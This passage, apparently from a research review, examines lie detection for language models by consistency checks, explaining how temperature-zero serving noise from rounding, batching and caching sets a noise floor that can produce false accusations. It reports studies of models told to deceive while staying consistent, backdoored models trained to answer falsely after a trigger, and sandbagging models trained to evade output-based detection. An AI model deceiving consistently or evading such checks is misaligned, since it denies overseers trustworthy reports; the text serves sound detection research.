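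Stability also depends on the model. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini answered nearly all rephrasings of a yes-or-no question the same way, while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 came closer to an even split. A weak model's honest answers could therefore vary more than a strong model's lies, so a threshold chosen for one model may be wrong for another.

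A tester needs evidence beyond the amount of disagreement to tell a liar from a guesser. One option is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be true. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) did this with three open-weight models in *Confidently Deceptive*, and also asked how firmly each model could defend its answer if challenged. When the answers were deceptive, the models often rated their ability to defend them higher than the likelihood that they were true. A low reported likelihood of truth identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when a prompt asked for falsehoods, and up to 0.89 when it did not.

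This is promising because the method needs only text and is a more direct attempt to measure belief than counting disagreements. But a model that is guessing honestly may also report low belief. And some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely after a hidden trigger reported high belief in those false answers, which weakened the signal.

### Lies that stay the same

Consistency checks also miss any lie that a model can repeat consistently. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) told several models to deceive the user and stay consistent. The questions covered trivia, translation and arithmetic. They counted a false answer as deceptive only if the model could answer correctly without the instruction. After each deceptive answer, they gave the model an unrelated task, then asked a paraphrase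 of the original question or a related one.

When GPT-4o deceived a second time, its new answer was consistent with the first in about 87% of cases. The figure was 75% for o1 and between 47% and 59% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. These percentages exclude cases in which the model stopped deceiving, which matter just as much to a consistency check. With the instruction in the system prompt, GPT-4o gave 309 deceptive first answers. It deceived again in 226 of those cases, and in 198 the two answers were consistent, so it maintained about 64% of its original lies. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 463 deceptive first answers, deceived again in 34 cases and was consistent in 16, so it maintained only about 3%.

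A consistency check would have found many inconsistencies in Gemini's answers and far fewer in GPT-4o's. But the follow-up questions came in the same conversation, where the model had access to its first answer. Resampling in a fresh conversation removes that access, so lies might vary more there. The instruction to stay consistent makes lies vary less, so they might also vary more without it.

A model trained to give a particular false reply may repeat it without such care, as steadily as an honest model repeats a fact. That reply is a lie only if the model still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. The stability of these models' answers may therefore reveal little about lying. For sandbagging, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in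 *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that detection from a model's outputs was not robust when an opposing team had trained the models to evade it.

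## Why do identical calls at temperature zero return different answers?

Decoding at temperature zero involves no random draw, so if an unchanged model answers the contract question with "yes" one evening and "no" the next morning, its logits must have differed between the two calls. They differ because computers round numbers as they add them, which makes the sum depend on the order of addition, and a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one.

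### Addition depends on order

A large model performs billions of multiplications and additions to produce one token. To save memory and time, servers commonly run these in *bfloat16*, a number format with 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the magnitude and seven for the digits. That gives a little more than two decimal digits of precision. The computer rounds every result to the nearest value the format can hold. The gaps between these values widen as the numbers grow, from about 0.0078 between 1 and 2 to 0.125 between 16 and 32.

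*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a sum, using the numbers 1.0, 0.0016 and 0.0027, whose exact sum is 1.0043. (This is a different group from the Yuan and colleagues who studied moral dilemmas.) Suppose the computer rounds to bfloat16 after each addition. If it starts with 1.0 and adds 0.0016, it gets 1.0016, which rounds to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.0. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 because it is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1.0.

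A 32-bit format, which has 23 bits for the digits, gives the same result in both orders here. It reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the order still changes the last bits of other sums. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, using ordinary Python arithmetic, and got 102 different results.

### Why other people's requests matter

A provider's server handles many requests together in a *batch* because a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, works most efficiently when all its cores are busy. A routine called a *kernel* carries out each operation on the GPU. Engineers write kernels for speed, and the fastest way to divide a sum among the cores depends on how many requests are in the batch.

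With a large batch, each core can add all of one request's numbers in order. With a small batch, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines their partial results. In the example above, a single core adding from left to right would get 1.0. If one core held the 1.0 while another added the two small numbers, the combined result would be 1.0078.

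According to Thinking Machines Lab, three operations in a language model involve sums of this kind:

- *RMSNorm* rescales a list of numbers by the square root of their average square, so it has to add up all the squares.
- *Matrix multiplication* produces each output by adding up a long list of products. For small batches, a kernel may split that list, or use a different hardware instruction that adds in its own order.
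- *Attention* combines information from the earlier tokens, so it also adds along the length of the text. Its order can depend on how the server has divided that text.

The remaining operations treat each number separately, so batch size doesn't normally affect them.

The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the model at that moment, which the tester can neither see nor control. Their requests affect the tester's answer only by changing the order in which numbers are added. The same thing can happen on CPUs and Google's TPU chips.

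Thinking Machines Lab points out that the *forward pass*, the computation that turns a text into logits, typically contains no kernels that add results in whatever order the GPU cores finish. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. Some kernels do add results in that unpredictable order, and a more popular explanation is that this makes the answers differ. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, saying that the order of addition depends on how the GPU schedules its threads.

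Tests on whole models support this. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text through a model twice alone and then in a batch. The second solo run never changed a token in any valid test, but the batched run often did. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) also reports that rerunning the same batch gave exactly the same scores.

Serving noise therefore differs from the random draw in sampling. A given request follows one of a small number of arithmetic paths, and the server's load helps determine which. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates this with one prompt run on Qwen3-8B in five settings. The output was the same when the prompt ran alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128. In a batch of eight copies, the text changed at token 58. A tester who makes ten calls when traffic is low may get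 ten identical answers and wrongly conclude that the model's output is repeatable.

It is not clear whether busier servers produce noisier output. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that token probabilities varied more as the batch grew from 2 to 16. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller batches. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, the typical shift hardly changed between batches of 2 and 64. These studies used different hardware and compared different things, so all three results may be correct.

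The effect of batching also depends on the length of the text. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty gave a small Qwen model texts of 512 tokens, batching never changed the gap between the top two logits. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed that gap at more than half of the steps, but a batch of 32 never did. They conclude that a published flip rate means little without the text length and batch size. Someone testing a hosted model does not know the batch size.

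### Caches, split prompts and hardware

*Prompt caching* can also change the order of addition. The server stores the model's internal results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins the same way. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of an attention kernel that processes text in blocks of 32 tokens. A 128-token text with nothing cached fills four blocks. If 80 of the tokens are cached and 48 are new, a kernel that handles the two parts separately needs three blocks for the first and two for the second, so it groups the numbers differently and may get a slightly different result. Resampling is particularly likely to trigger this because the tester sends the same prompt repeatedly, and the first call may fill the cache that later calls use.

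The server can also process a long prompt in several parts so that it doesn't delay other requests. Whether and where it splits the prompt can depend on the load. A prompt containing a whole contract is long enough for this to matter.

A third shortcut is *speculative decoding*, in which a quick method, often a smaller model, drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. With exact arithmetic, this would never change a greedy answer. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) tested it on Qwen3-0.6B in bfloat16, comparing 128-token answers with those the model gave when it processed one token at a time. Checking four tokens at a time changed 90 of the 150 answers. The one-at-a-time method was no closer to a 32-bit calculation than the other methods were, so if two greedy answers differ for this reason, there is no basis for treating either one as the model's real answer over the other.

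Hardware adds further variation. A large model may run on several GPUs, each of which computes part of a sum. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities generally varied more with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on Nvidia's A100 chips than on its L40S chips. A provider may also send identical requests to different types of GPU. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing patients' details from medical notes, lists such routing as one reason the outputs of models on Amazon's cloud service can vary at temperature zero. Restarting a server can also add variation. According to *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), the widely used serving software vLLM sets its cache size from the memory free at start-up, which affects how it later groups requests.

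An outside tester can sometimes see the resulting shifts directly. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the prompt "x" over two weeks in 2025, and the log probabilities the API returned kept fluctuating around their averages.

### How a small shift changes a token

Suppose exact arithmetic would give "yes" a logit of 12.04 and "no" a logit of 12.01. The nearest bfloat16 values are 12.0 and 12.0625, so "yes" rounds up, "no" rounds down, and greedy decoding returns "yes". If a different order of addition lowers the result for "yes" by 0.02 before this rounding, both logits become 12.0, and the answer depends on how the software breaks ties. If the new order also raises the result for "no" by 0.03, "no" rounds up to 12.0625 and greedy decoding returns "no".

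Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured shifts of this kind at 32,640 steps in Qwen2.5-0.5B, comparing each text alone with the same text in a batch of 32. In bfloat16, the gap between the top two logits didn't change at half of the steps. The smallest change elsewhere was 0.0625, one step of the format, and only one change in a thousand was larger than about 0.375. The top token changed at 320 steps, about 1% of the total. In float16, which has three more bits for the digits, the shifts were eight times smaller and the top token changed at 45 steps. It didn't change at any step in 32-bit arithmetic.

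In another run with the finer 16-bit format, they recorded the gap between the top two logits before each change. All 62 changes occurred where the gap was below 0.05, although only 4.3% of the steps had a gap that small. They also trained a small model to leave wider gaps between its top two tokens. Batching then changed 38% of its answers to school mathematics problems, compared with 54% for a model trained on the same problems without this extra goal. The training had not altered the hardware's shifts, so this is good evidence that near-ties turn the shifts into different words.

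*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found similar rates in five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting only up to the first difference in each answer. The two competing tokens were always among the top three candidates in the four non-reasoning models, but only 77% of the time in the reasoning model.

If only two tokens matter, a gap of 0.375 corresponds to probabilities of 59% and 41% at temperature 1. A model that favours "yes" by 90% to 10% has a gap of 2.2, several times larger than nearly all the shifts in these tests. Serving noise should therefore change a one-word answer only when the options have fairly similar probabilities.

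Long prompts may be a partial exception. *Factorized Context Attention* used Qwen3-4B to answer multiple-choice questions about long English texts, first one at a time and then in batches of eight. Batching changed the scores of the answer options by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75. Only five or six of the 225 answers changed, depending on the answering method, so the top options' scores can't have been close on most questions.

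### One token in a long answer

Longer answers are more likely to differ between identical calls, because any token can change. If each token has a 0.5% chance of changing, independently of the others, a one-token answer stays the same 99.5% of the time, a 100-token answer about 61% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because in practice the changes are concentrated where the model's top candidates for the next token are nearly tied.

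In September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with a limit of 1,000 tokens per response. They got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times, so two responses picked at random would have matched at most about 8% of the time. Yet all 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference was not a contradiction.

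Once a token changes, the model continues from different text, so everything after it can differ. Chu and colleagues' measurements suggest that this divergence is abrupt. They compared the internal results that the model stores for each token with those from a fixed reference run. The differences stayed small and level until the first changed token, where they jumped by a factor of at least 12. That token changed because two candidates were nearly tied, so a small rounding error changed which one the model chose. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, describe small errors as accumulating over a long answer.

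Reasoning models are especially prone to this variation because they write so much before they answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes.

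One pair of answers shows how a reasoning trace can split. In the first, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In the second, the two words were practically tied, with "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities implies a logit gap of 0.125, which is exactly one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32. A shift of a single step was therefore enough to remove the model's preference for "know", and the rest of the reasoning diverged from that word on.

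The consequences were largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the reasoning models, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. Across the 12 configurations, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or almost three problems, and the length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both kinds of variation disappeared in all four models on this test.

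On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers differed somewhere between configurations, but its accuracy varied by only about 1 point. Evidently, many different lines of reasoning led to the same result. Overall accuracy can also hide individual changes, since an answer that becomes wrong cancels out one that becomes right.

Agents that take many actions in a row show larger effects. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of a web-development test, with all calls at temperature zero. The setups differed only in what happened after a failure, so the first attempts should have been identical. Yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other with one model, as did 104 of 820 (12.7%) with a second. These agents also run code and respond to its output, so some of the variation may come from the test environment instead of the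 model's servers.

When a model reasons at length before answering, a high probability on its final answer is weaker evidence that a repeated call will return the same answer. The model might give "yes" a 99% probability in one run and "no" a 99% probability in the next, because two candidate tokens were almost equally likely hundreds of tokens earlier and the runs split there. A tester could not detect that near-tie from the log probabilities of the final answer, and could not see where the runs split if the API hides the reasoning.

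### Different words or different answers?

Most consistency checks, including MASK and C³, compare the meaning of answers rather than their exact wording. Serving noise therefore affects these detectors only when it changes that meaning, which happens much less often than a change in wording.

*Exact on Paper* (2026) sent the same requests to a server repeatedly. In some repeats its researchers first restarted the server, and in others they also changed the order of the requests. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) sent 70 prompts to its own server, first one at a time and then from eight senders at once, and recorded the label the model gave each document. In both studies the differences between runs vanished when the server ran batch-invariant kernels, so sampling can't have caused them.

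In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four models 876 harmful requests and had another model judge whether each response refused, partly complied or complied. At temperature zero, each model answered every request five times. Larsen could compare the response texts for two of the models.

| Study | What varied | Texts that changed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exact on Paper* | Server restarted | 24.6% | 3.0% |
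| *Exact on Paper* | Requests reordered | 29.0% | 3.6% |
| *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* | Eight senders at once | 83% | 7% |
| Larsen, Llama 3.1 8B | Any difference among five responses | 26.6% | 5.1% |
| Larsen, Qwen 2.5 7B | Any difference among five responses | 82.4% | 9.2% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because five responses have more chances to differ than two. But in every row, the text changed at least five times as often as the answer. Correctness changed even less often than the answer. In *Exact on Paper*, restarting the server changed whether an answer counted as correct in only 1.4% of cases, because sometimes one wrong answer replaced another.

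The judge caused some of the apparent answer changes in Larsen's results. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge assigned mixed labels to nine of these sets. At least nine of that model's 81 apparent changes at temperature zero were therefore measurement errors. The judge was a hosted Claude model running at its default temperature, which added sampling noise. A MASK-style check has the same weakness if its judge samples randomly.

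### Compared with sampling noise

Larsen also measured how often a single response from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of five at the same temperature. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. The 1.3% disagreement at temperature zero is compatible with the 5.1% of changed answers in the table. If one response in five differs, a single response still agrees with the majority 80% of the time, so 1.3% disagreement could come from about 6% of requests, each with one odd response. The majority also includes the response being tested, which raises both agreement percentages.

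At temperature 1, the model changed its answer at least once on 23.6% of the requests, more than four times the rate at temperature zero. Sampling is therefore the larger source of noise here, although serving noise is not negligible.

How consistently a model answers depends on its confidence as well as on temperature. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times with random sampling turned on. At temperature 1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose the same option at least nine times on 50% of the questions, compared with 94% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The smaller model would probably also have more near-ties at temperature zero, although the study did not test this.

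Fu and colleagues examined what serving noise does to the probabilities themselves. They ran each test prompt 50 times on a single GPU alongside other requests, using several models and four types of chip. About 90% of the token probabilities they recorded varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The logits varied by similar amounts throughout, but the probabilities moved mainly when they were between 0.1 and 0.9. For two competing tokens, the softmax formula explains why. If p is the probability of one token and the gap between the logits changes by a small amount δ, then

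change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × δ

A shift of 0.125 moves a probability of 50% by about 3 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only about 0.1. Model size made little difference among versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and neither did the chip. Fu and colleagues infer that the noise is about the same across models, and that some give less stable answers because they have more probabilities in the middle range or write longer answers.

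They also conclude that serving noise can substantially affect text at temperatures above zero. For a consistency check based on short answers, the extra effect is probably too small to notice. Suppose a model says "yes" with 60% probability, so two sampled answers disagree 48% of the time. If serving noise raises that probability to 63% for one of the two calls, the answers disagree 47% of the time. Nearly all the disagreement comes from random sampling. Serving noise matters mainly when the tester has set the temperature to zero to remove that randomness and expects the answers to match.

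### Measurements on hosted models

Most of these experiments used small open-weight models on the researchers' own machines. Measuring through commercial APIs makes the cause harder to pinpoint, because the researchers can't control the servers, but it is closer to the conditions a tester works under.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared answers across repeated API calls. On ARC, a set of school science questions, repeated answers agreed at least 99% of the time for GPT-5.3 Instant and for the Claude and Gemini models. Agreement was lower on harder or more debatable questions. For GPT-5.3 Instant, it was 89.8% on AITA, which asks who is in the wrong in personal disputes, and 84.6% on AA-Omniscience, a difficult test of factual knowledge. These figures include any sampling noise, so serving noise alone may be much smaller. Near-ties would produce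 this pattern, because an honest model's answers would vary most on questions where its top answers are almost equally likely.

The medical-device study also tested fourteen deployments of various models, with five runs on each of two days. For thirteen of them, labels differed no more between the days than within a day. The exception was gemini-3.8-flash, tested through two Google services. On each day, it gave every prompt the same label in all five runs, so a one-day test would have shown no variation in labels. But between days, the label changed for one prompt on one service and two on the other, although the model's name stayed the same. The chance that two of its full outputs differed rose from 1–9% within a day to 18–52% across days. The cause could be different hardware, different serving software or a change to the model itself.

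## When does this variation mislead a lie detector?

Some answers in a consistency check would disagree even if the change of context had no effect on the model. The *noise floor* is the rate at which answers disagree when the prompt and context stay the same. A detector goes wrong when it treats this background disagreement as a sign of lying. For yes-or-no questions, simple algebra gives the amount of disagreement that is background.

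### Noise floor and signal

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability a in context A, such as a neutral question, and with probability b in context B, such as the same question under pressure. Two independent answers, one from each context, disagree if exactly one of them is "yes":

disagreement across contexts = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab

If the tester asks twice in context A instead, the answers disagree with probability 2a(1 − a). In context B the figure is 2b(1 − b). The average of the two is

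average disagreement within contexts = a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) = a + b − a² − b²

Subtracting this from the disagreement across contexts leaves a² − 2ab + b², which is (a − b)². Therefore

disagreement across contexts = average disagreement within contexts + (a − b)²

The average disagreement within contexts is the noise floor. The term (a − b)² is the signal, because it is zero unless the context changes how often the model says "yes".

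In the contract example, an honest model that answers "yes" 90% of the time in both contexts will contradict itself in 18% of pairs, entirely because of the noise floor. If pressure lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 30%, the answers disagree 66% of the time. The noise floor accounts for 30 of those percentage points and the signal for 36. The signal is the square of the change in probability, so small changes barely raise the disagreement rate. A drop from 60% to 50% adds one percentage point to a noise floor of 49%.

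The same split works for questions with more than two answers. If p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities of answer c in the two contexts, the signal is ½ Σ_c (p(c) − q(c))². *Is This Your Final Answer?* uses a measure of this kind, which compares 30 answers to a question with 30 answers to the same question after an irrelevant opening sentence, then subtracts the disagreement within each set. The paper also tests a simpler score that leaves the noise floor in. On a test of short factual questions, the two scores were about equally good at predicting whether answers were correct, with AUROCs of 0.823 and 0.813.

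A lie detector still has to remove the noise floor, which is how much a model's answers vary within one context. A model whose answers vary this way is often unsure, and unsure answers are often wrong, so the noise floor helps predict mistakes. But a lie detector that leaves it in counts honest uncertainty as evidence of lying. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* draws a similar line between guessing, which varies unsystematically, and deception, which varies with the context. Guessing raises the noise floor, deception of this kind raises the signal, and giving the same wrong answer every time raises neither.

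A large signal still doesn't prove a lie, since anything that differs between the contexts can produce it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing a prompt's formatting, but not its meaning, shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Pressure can also change a model's preference for a word. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked hosted models whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. Disagreement from the user often pushed both answers towards "no". Because "no" expresses opposite verdicts on the two questions, a tester who asks only one may mistake part of this shift for a change in the model's judgment.

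Role-play causes a harder problem. Smith and colleagues discuss a MASK prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but between the spoken lines it described the agent's posture and voice, as in a novel. The benchmark's procedure would label this reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation. Subtracting the noise floor would not settle whether the reply was a lie, because the model's answers really do differ between contexts and only the interpretation of that difference is in doubt.

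### Why near-ties raise both

Huang and Zhang's main experiment measured background changes in verdicts separately from the effect of pressure. They tested eleven hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories. Each conversation contained a verdict the model had already given, a line in which the user disagreed, and a request to answer again. A matched control omitted only the user's line, so its rate of changed verdicts shows how often verdicts would have changed without the disagreement.

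On an arithmetic task run the same way, that background rate reached 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A tester without the control would have attributed those changes to the user's pressure.

The researchers had also drawn 21 verdicts per story to see how settled each model was on it. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when at least four of the 21 verdicts differed from the rest than when all 21 agreed. Near-tied questions therefore tend to have both a high noise floor and a large response to context.

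One reason is that, as with serving noise, the same shift in the logits changes a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. Suppose pressure lowers the logit of "yes" by 2.2 relative to "no". If the probability of "yes" started at 50%, it falls to 10%, and the signal is 0.16. If it started at 99%, it falls only to about 92%, and the signal is about 0.005, roughly 30 times smaller. A detector that ranks questions by their signal will therefore put many uncertain ones near the top, even after it has removed the noise floor correctly.

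### From contradictions to accusations

A tester usually asks many questions and needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose an honest model faces 20 pairs of questions, with fresh calls for each pair, and each pair has a 5% chance of disagreeing by accident. Under the rule "flag any contradiction", the tester accuses the model unless all 20 pairs agree:

P(at least one contradiction) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

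If the tester flags only models with three or more contradictions, the chance of a false accusation falls to about 7.5%, because the probabilities of zero, one and two contradictions are 0.3585, 0.3774 and 0.1887.

A 5% rate is plausible for a hosted model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score other models' responses three times at temperature zero. Haiku gave the same score in all three runs for 94% of items, so any two runs disagreed on roughly 4% to 6% of items. Yes-or-no answers would probably change less often than these numerical scores. But even if only 1% of pairs disagree by accident, the "any contradiction" rule still flags the honest model as lying 18% of the time.

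These false accusations make up a larger share of the flags when lies are rare. If 100 of 10,000 cases involve a lying model and the detector catches 90% of the lies, it produces 90 correct flags. With a separate set of 20 pairs for each case and a 1% noise floor, the "any contradiction" rule also flags about 1,800 of the 9,900 honest cases, so fewer than 5% of its flags are correct. The table gives the results for both rules, assuming each catches 90% of the lies.

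| Accidental disagreement per pair | Rule | Honest cases flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Any contradiction | 64% | 1.4% |
| 5% | Three or more | 7.5% | 11% |
| 1% | Any contradiction | 18% | 4.8% |
| 1% | Three or more | 0.1% | 90% |

The stricter rule catches 90% of lies if lying models contradict themselves in about a quarter of pairs, but only 32% if they do so in a tenth of pairs. In the second case, the "any contradiction" rule catches 88%. A tester who wants few false accusations therefore needs lies to produce contradictions at a rate far above the noise floor.

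How much these errors matter depends on what happens after a flag. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" that lie detectors will be one of several tools in an audit from a "strong hope" that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A flag that is correct 4.8% of the time still makes a lie about five times as likely as before, which may justify a closer look but can't support an accusation. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors in real use need strict limits on false positives, because too many flags penalise honest models.

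The "any contradiction" rule is also more likely to flag an honest model as lying when more pairs are tested. At a 5% noise floor, it does so 87% of the time after 40 pairs and more than 99% of the time after 100. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, points out the same flaw in reports of how often an agent "diverged at least once". That figure can only rise with more runs, so a result from five runs is not comparable with one from three. The proportion of pairs that disagree does not rise just because more pairs are tested.

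Counting contradictions is also misleading when the pairs share answers. A C³-style check with five versions of a yes-or-no question compares five answers in ten pairs. If one answer differs from the other four, there are four contradictions, and if the answers split three to two, there are six. The count can never be one, two or three, so the "three or more" rule is no stricter than "any contradiction". If each pair has a 5% chance of disagreeing, both rules flag an honest model as lying about 12% of the time. With ten pairs that shared no answers, the "three or more" rule would do so only about 1% of the time.

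### When random sampling absorbs serving noise

In these calculations, the noise floor can come from random sampling, the servers or both. At temperature 1, serving noise adds little to the disagreement between short answers. If it varies independently from call to call, it becomes part of the average over random samples.

Suppose serving noise slightly changes the probability of "yes" on each call, independently of every other call. If the average probability is ā, each answer is "yes" with probability ā, and two answers are both "yes" with probability ā². They disagree with probability 2ā(1 − ā), as they would if the probability were ā on every call.

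For example, suppose the probability on each call is either 57% or 63%, chosen at random with equal chance. Two answers then disagree 48% of the time, the same as if every call had used 60%. Collecting more answers doesn't reveal the variation, because any sequence of answers is exactly as likely as it would be with a fixed 60%.

Serving noise can slightly change the average rate of "yes" answers because the softmax function is curved. If a model would answer "yes" 90% of the time without this noise, and the noise typically shifts the gap between the logits by 0.125, the average falls by only about 0.06 percentage points. A tester who samples at temperature 1 and estimates the noise floor from repeated calls can therefore ignore this kind of serving noise, provided that it is independent from call to call. The same applies to the recent hosted models that no longer accept a temperature setting.

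### When temperature zero makes small shifts matter

At temperature zero on a perfectly repeatable server, a and b can each be only 0 or 1, so the noise floor is zero. A rule that treats any difference between two answers as an effect of the context makes sense there, because nothing else could have changed the result.

On a hosted model, *a* is the share of calls in which "yes" has the higher logit after rounding. It is still practically 0 or 1 for clear-cut questions, but not when the two logits are nearly equal. Suppose "yes" is ahead by 0.05 in exact arithmetic, and serving noise changes that gap by a roughly normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then "yes" wins on about 69% of calls, and two identical calls disagree about 43% of the time, so a difference between two answers no longer shows that the context mattered. If "yes" were ahead by 1.0, the same noise would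 almost never change the answer.

An average noise floor hides this contrast. If 5% of a tester's questions are as close as the first example and the rest are clear-cut, the average is only about 2%. A tester who applied that average to every question would be far too confident that a contradiction on a near-tied question was more than noise. Most of the questions may be near-tied if the tester is asking about an ambiguous contract clause.

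### When calls share the same noise

Serving noise is also harder to rule out when it affects several calls in the same way. A tester might send 20 neutral questions in one burst and 20 pressured ones an hour later. Calls in the same burst may run under similar traffic and use the same cached prompt, so the server may add numbers in the same order each time. The answers within each burst will then resemble one another more than they would by chance.

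Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, ρ. If n answers have the same correlation ρ between every pair, the average of those answers is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of just 0.05, 20 calls carry the information of about 10. A thousand calls carry the information of fewer than 20, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

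A tester who ignores the correlation will mistake some differences between bursts for an effect of the context. Suppose the tester compares 20 neutral answers with 20 pressured ones, using a standard test that should wrongly flag an honest model 5% of the time. A correlation of 0.05 within each burst raises that rate to about 16%, or to about 42% with 100 answers in each burst. Larger bursts make the problem worse because a smaller gap between the averages is enough to flag the model, while the noise shared within each burst stays the same size.

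The size of the correlation on real servers is uncertain and probably depends on the temperature. At temperature 1, if the model is split evenly between "yes" and "no", a correlation of 0.05 means that the shared noise typically moves the probability of "yes" by about 11 percentage points. The logit shifts of 0.125 discussed earlier move it by only about 3 points. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.004, at which 20 calls would give about as much information as 19 independent ones. Serving noise alone should therefore cause little trouble at temperature 1, even if calls share it, unless a long chain of reasoning magnifies its effect.

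At temperature zero the correlation can be close to 1. If every call in a burst follows the same arithmetic path, 20 identical answers to a near-tied question give the tester little more information than one. The gemini-3.8-flash results described earlier fit this pattern, since labels changed only between days. A tester who collected neutral answers on the first day and pressured answers on the second could have seen perfect agreement within each context and a contradiction between them, which would look like strong evidence of a context effect even though the prompt did not cause the change.

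### Detectors that read scores

A detector that uses log probabilities doesn't need an answer to flip before noise affects it, since every small shift changes its score. The effect on its AUROC is usually small, however. Suppose the scores of honest answers and the scores of lies both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that lies score higher by d on average. If we subtract the score of a random honest answer from that of a random lie, the result has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

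AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A separation of d = 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, the same as Pacchiardi and colleagues' detector achieved with text answers in role-played scenarios.

Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of s to every score widens both distributions and reduces the separation from d to d / √(1 + s²). With d = 1, noise of 0.3 standard deviations lowers the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.75. The noise has to be as large as the original spread of the scores (s = 1) to lower it to 0.69.

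An AUROC loss of 0.01 is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained lie detectors on the outputs and log probabilities of four models. With the largest training set, changing the random seed typically changed the AUROC by about 0.01. Increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 examples raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.90. For a detector like this, the amount of training data matters much more than moderate noise in the scores.

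AUROC can make noise look less harmful than it is because it does not depend on the detector's threshold. Suppose a developer sets the threshold on a repeatable server so that only 1% of honest answers exceed it, then uses the detector on a hosted model with noisier scores. Noise with s = 0.3 raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 1.3%. Noise with s = 1 raises it to 5%, although AUROC falls by only 0.07. Setting the threshold on equally noisy scores would bring the false-alarm rate back down, but the detector would then catch fewer lies.

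Errors in setting a detector's threshold can have large effects even without serving noise. Cooney and colleagues re-examined an earlier detector that read models' activations and reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. They found a discrepancy in its code for setting the threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

### Evidence from labelled lies

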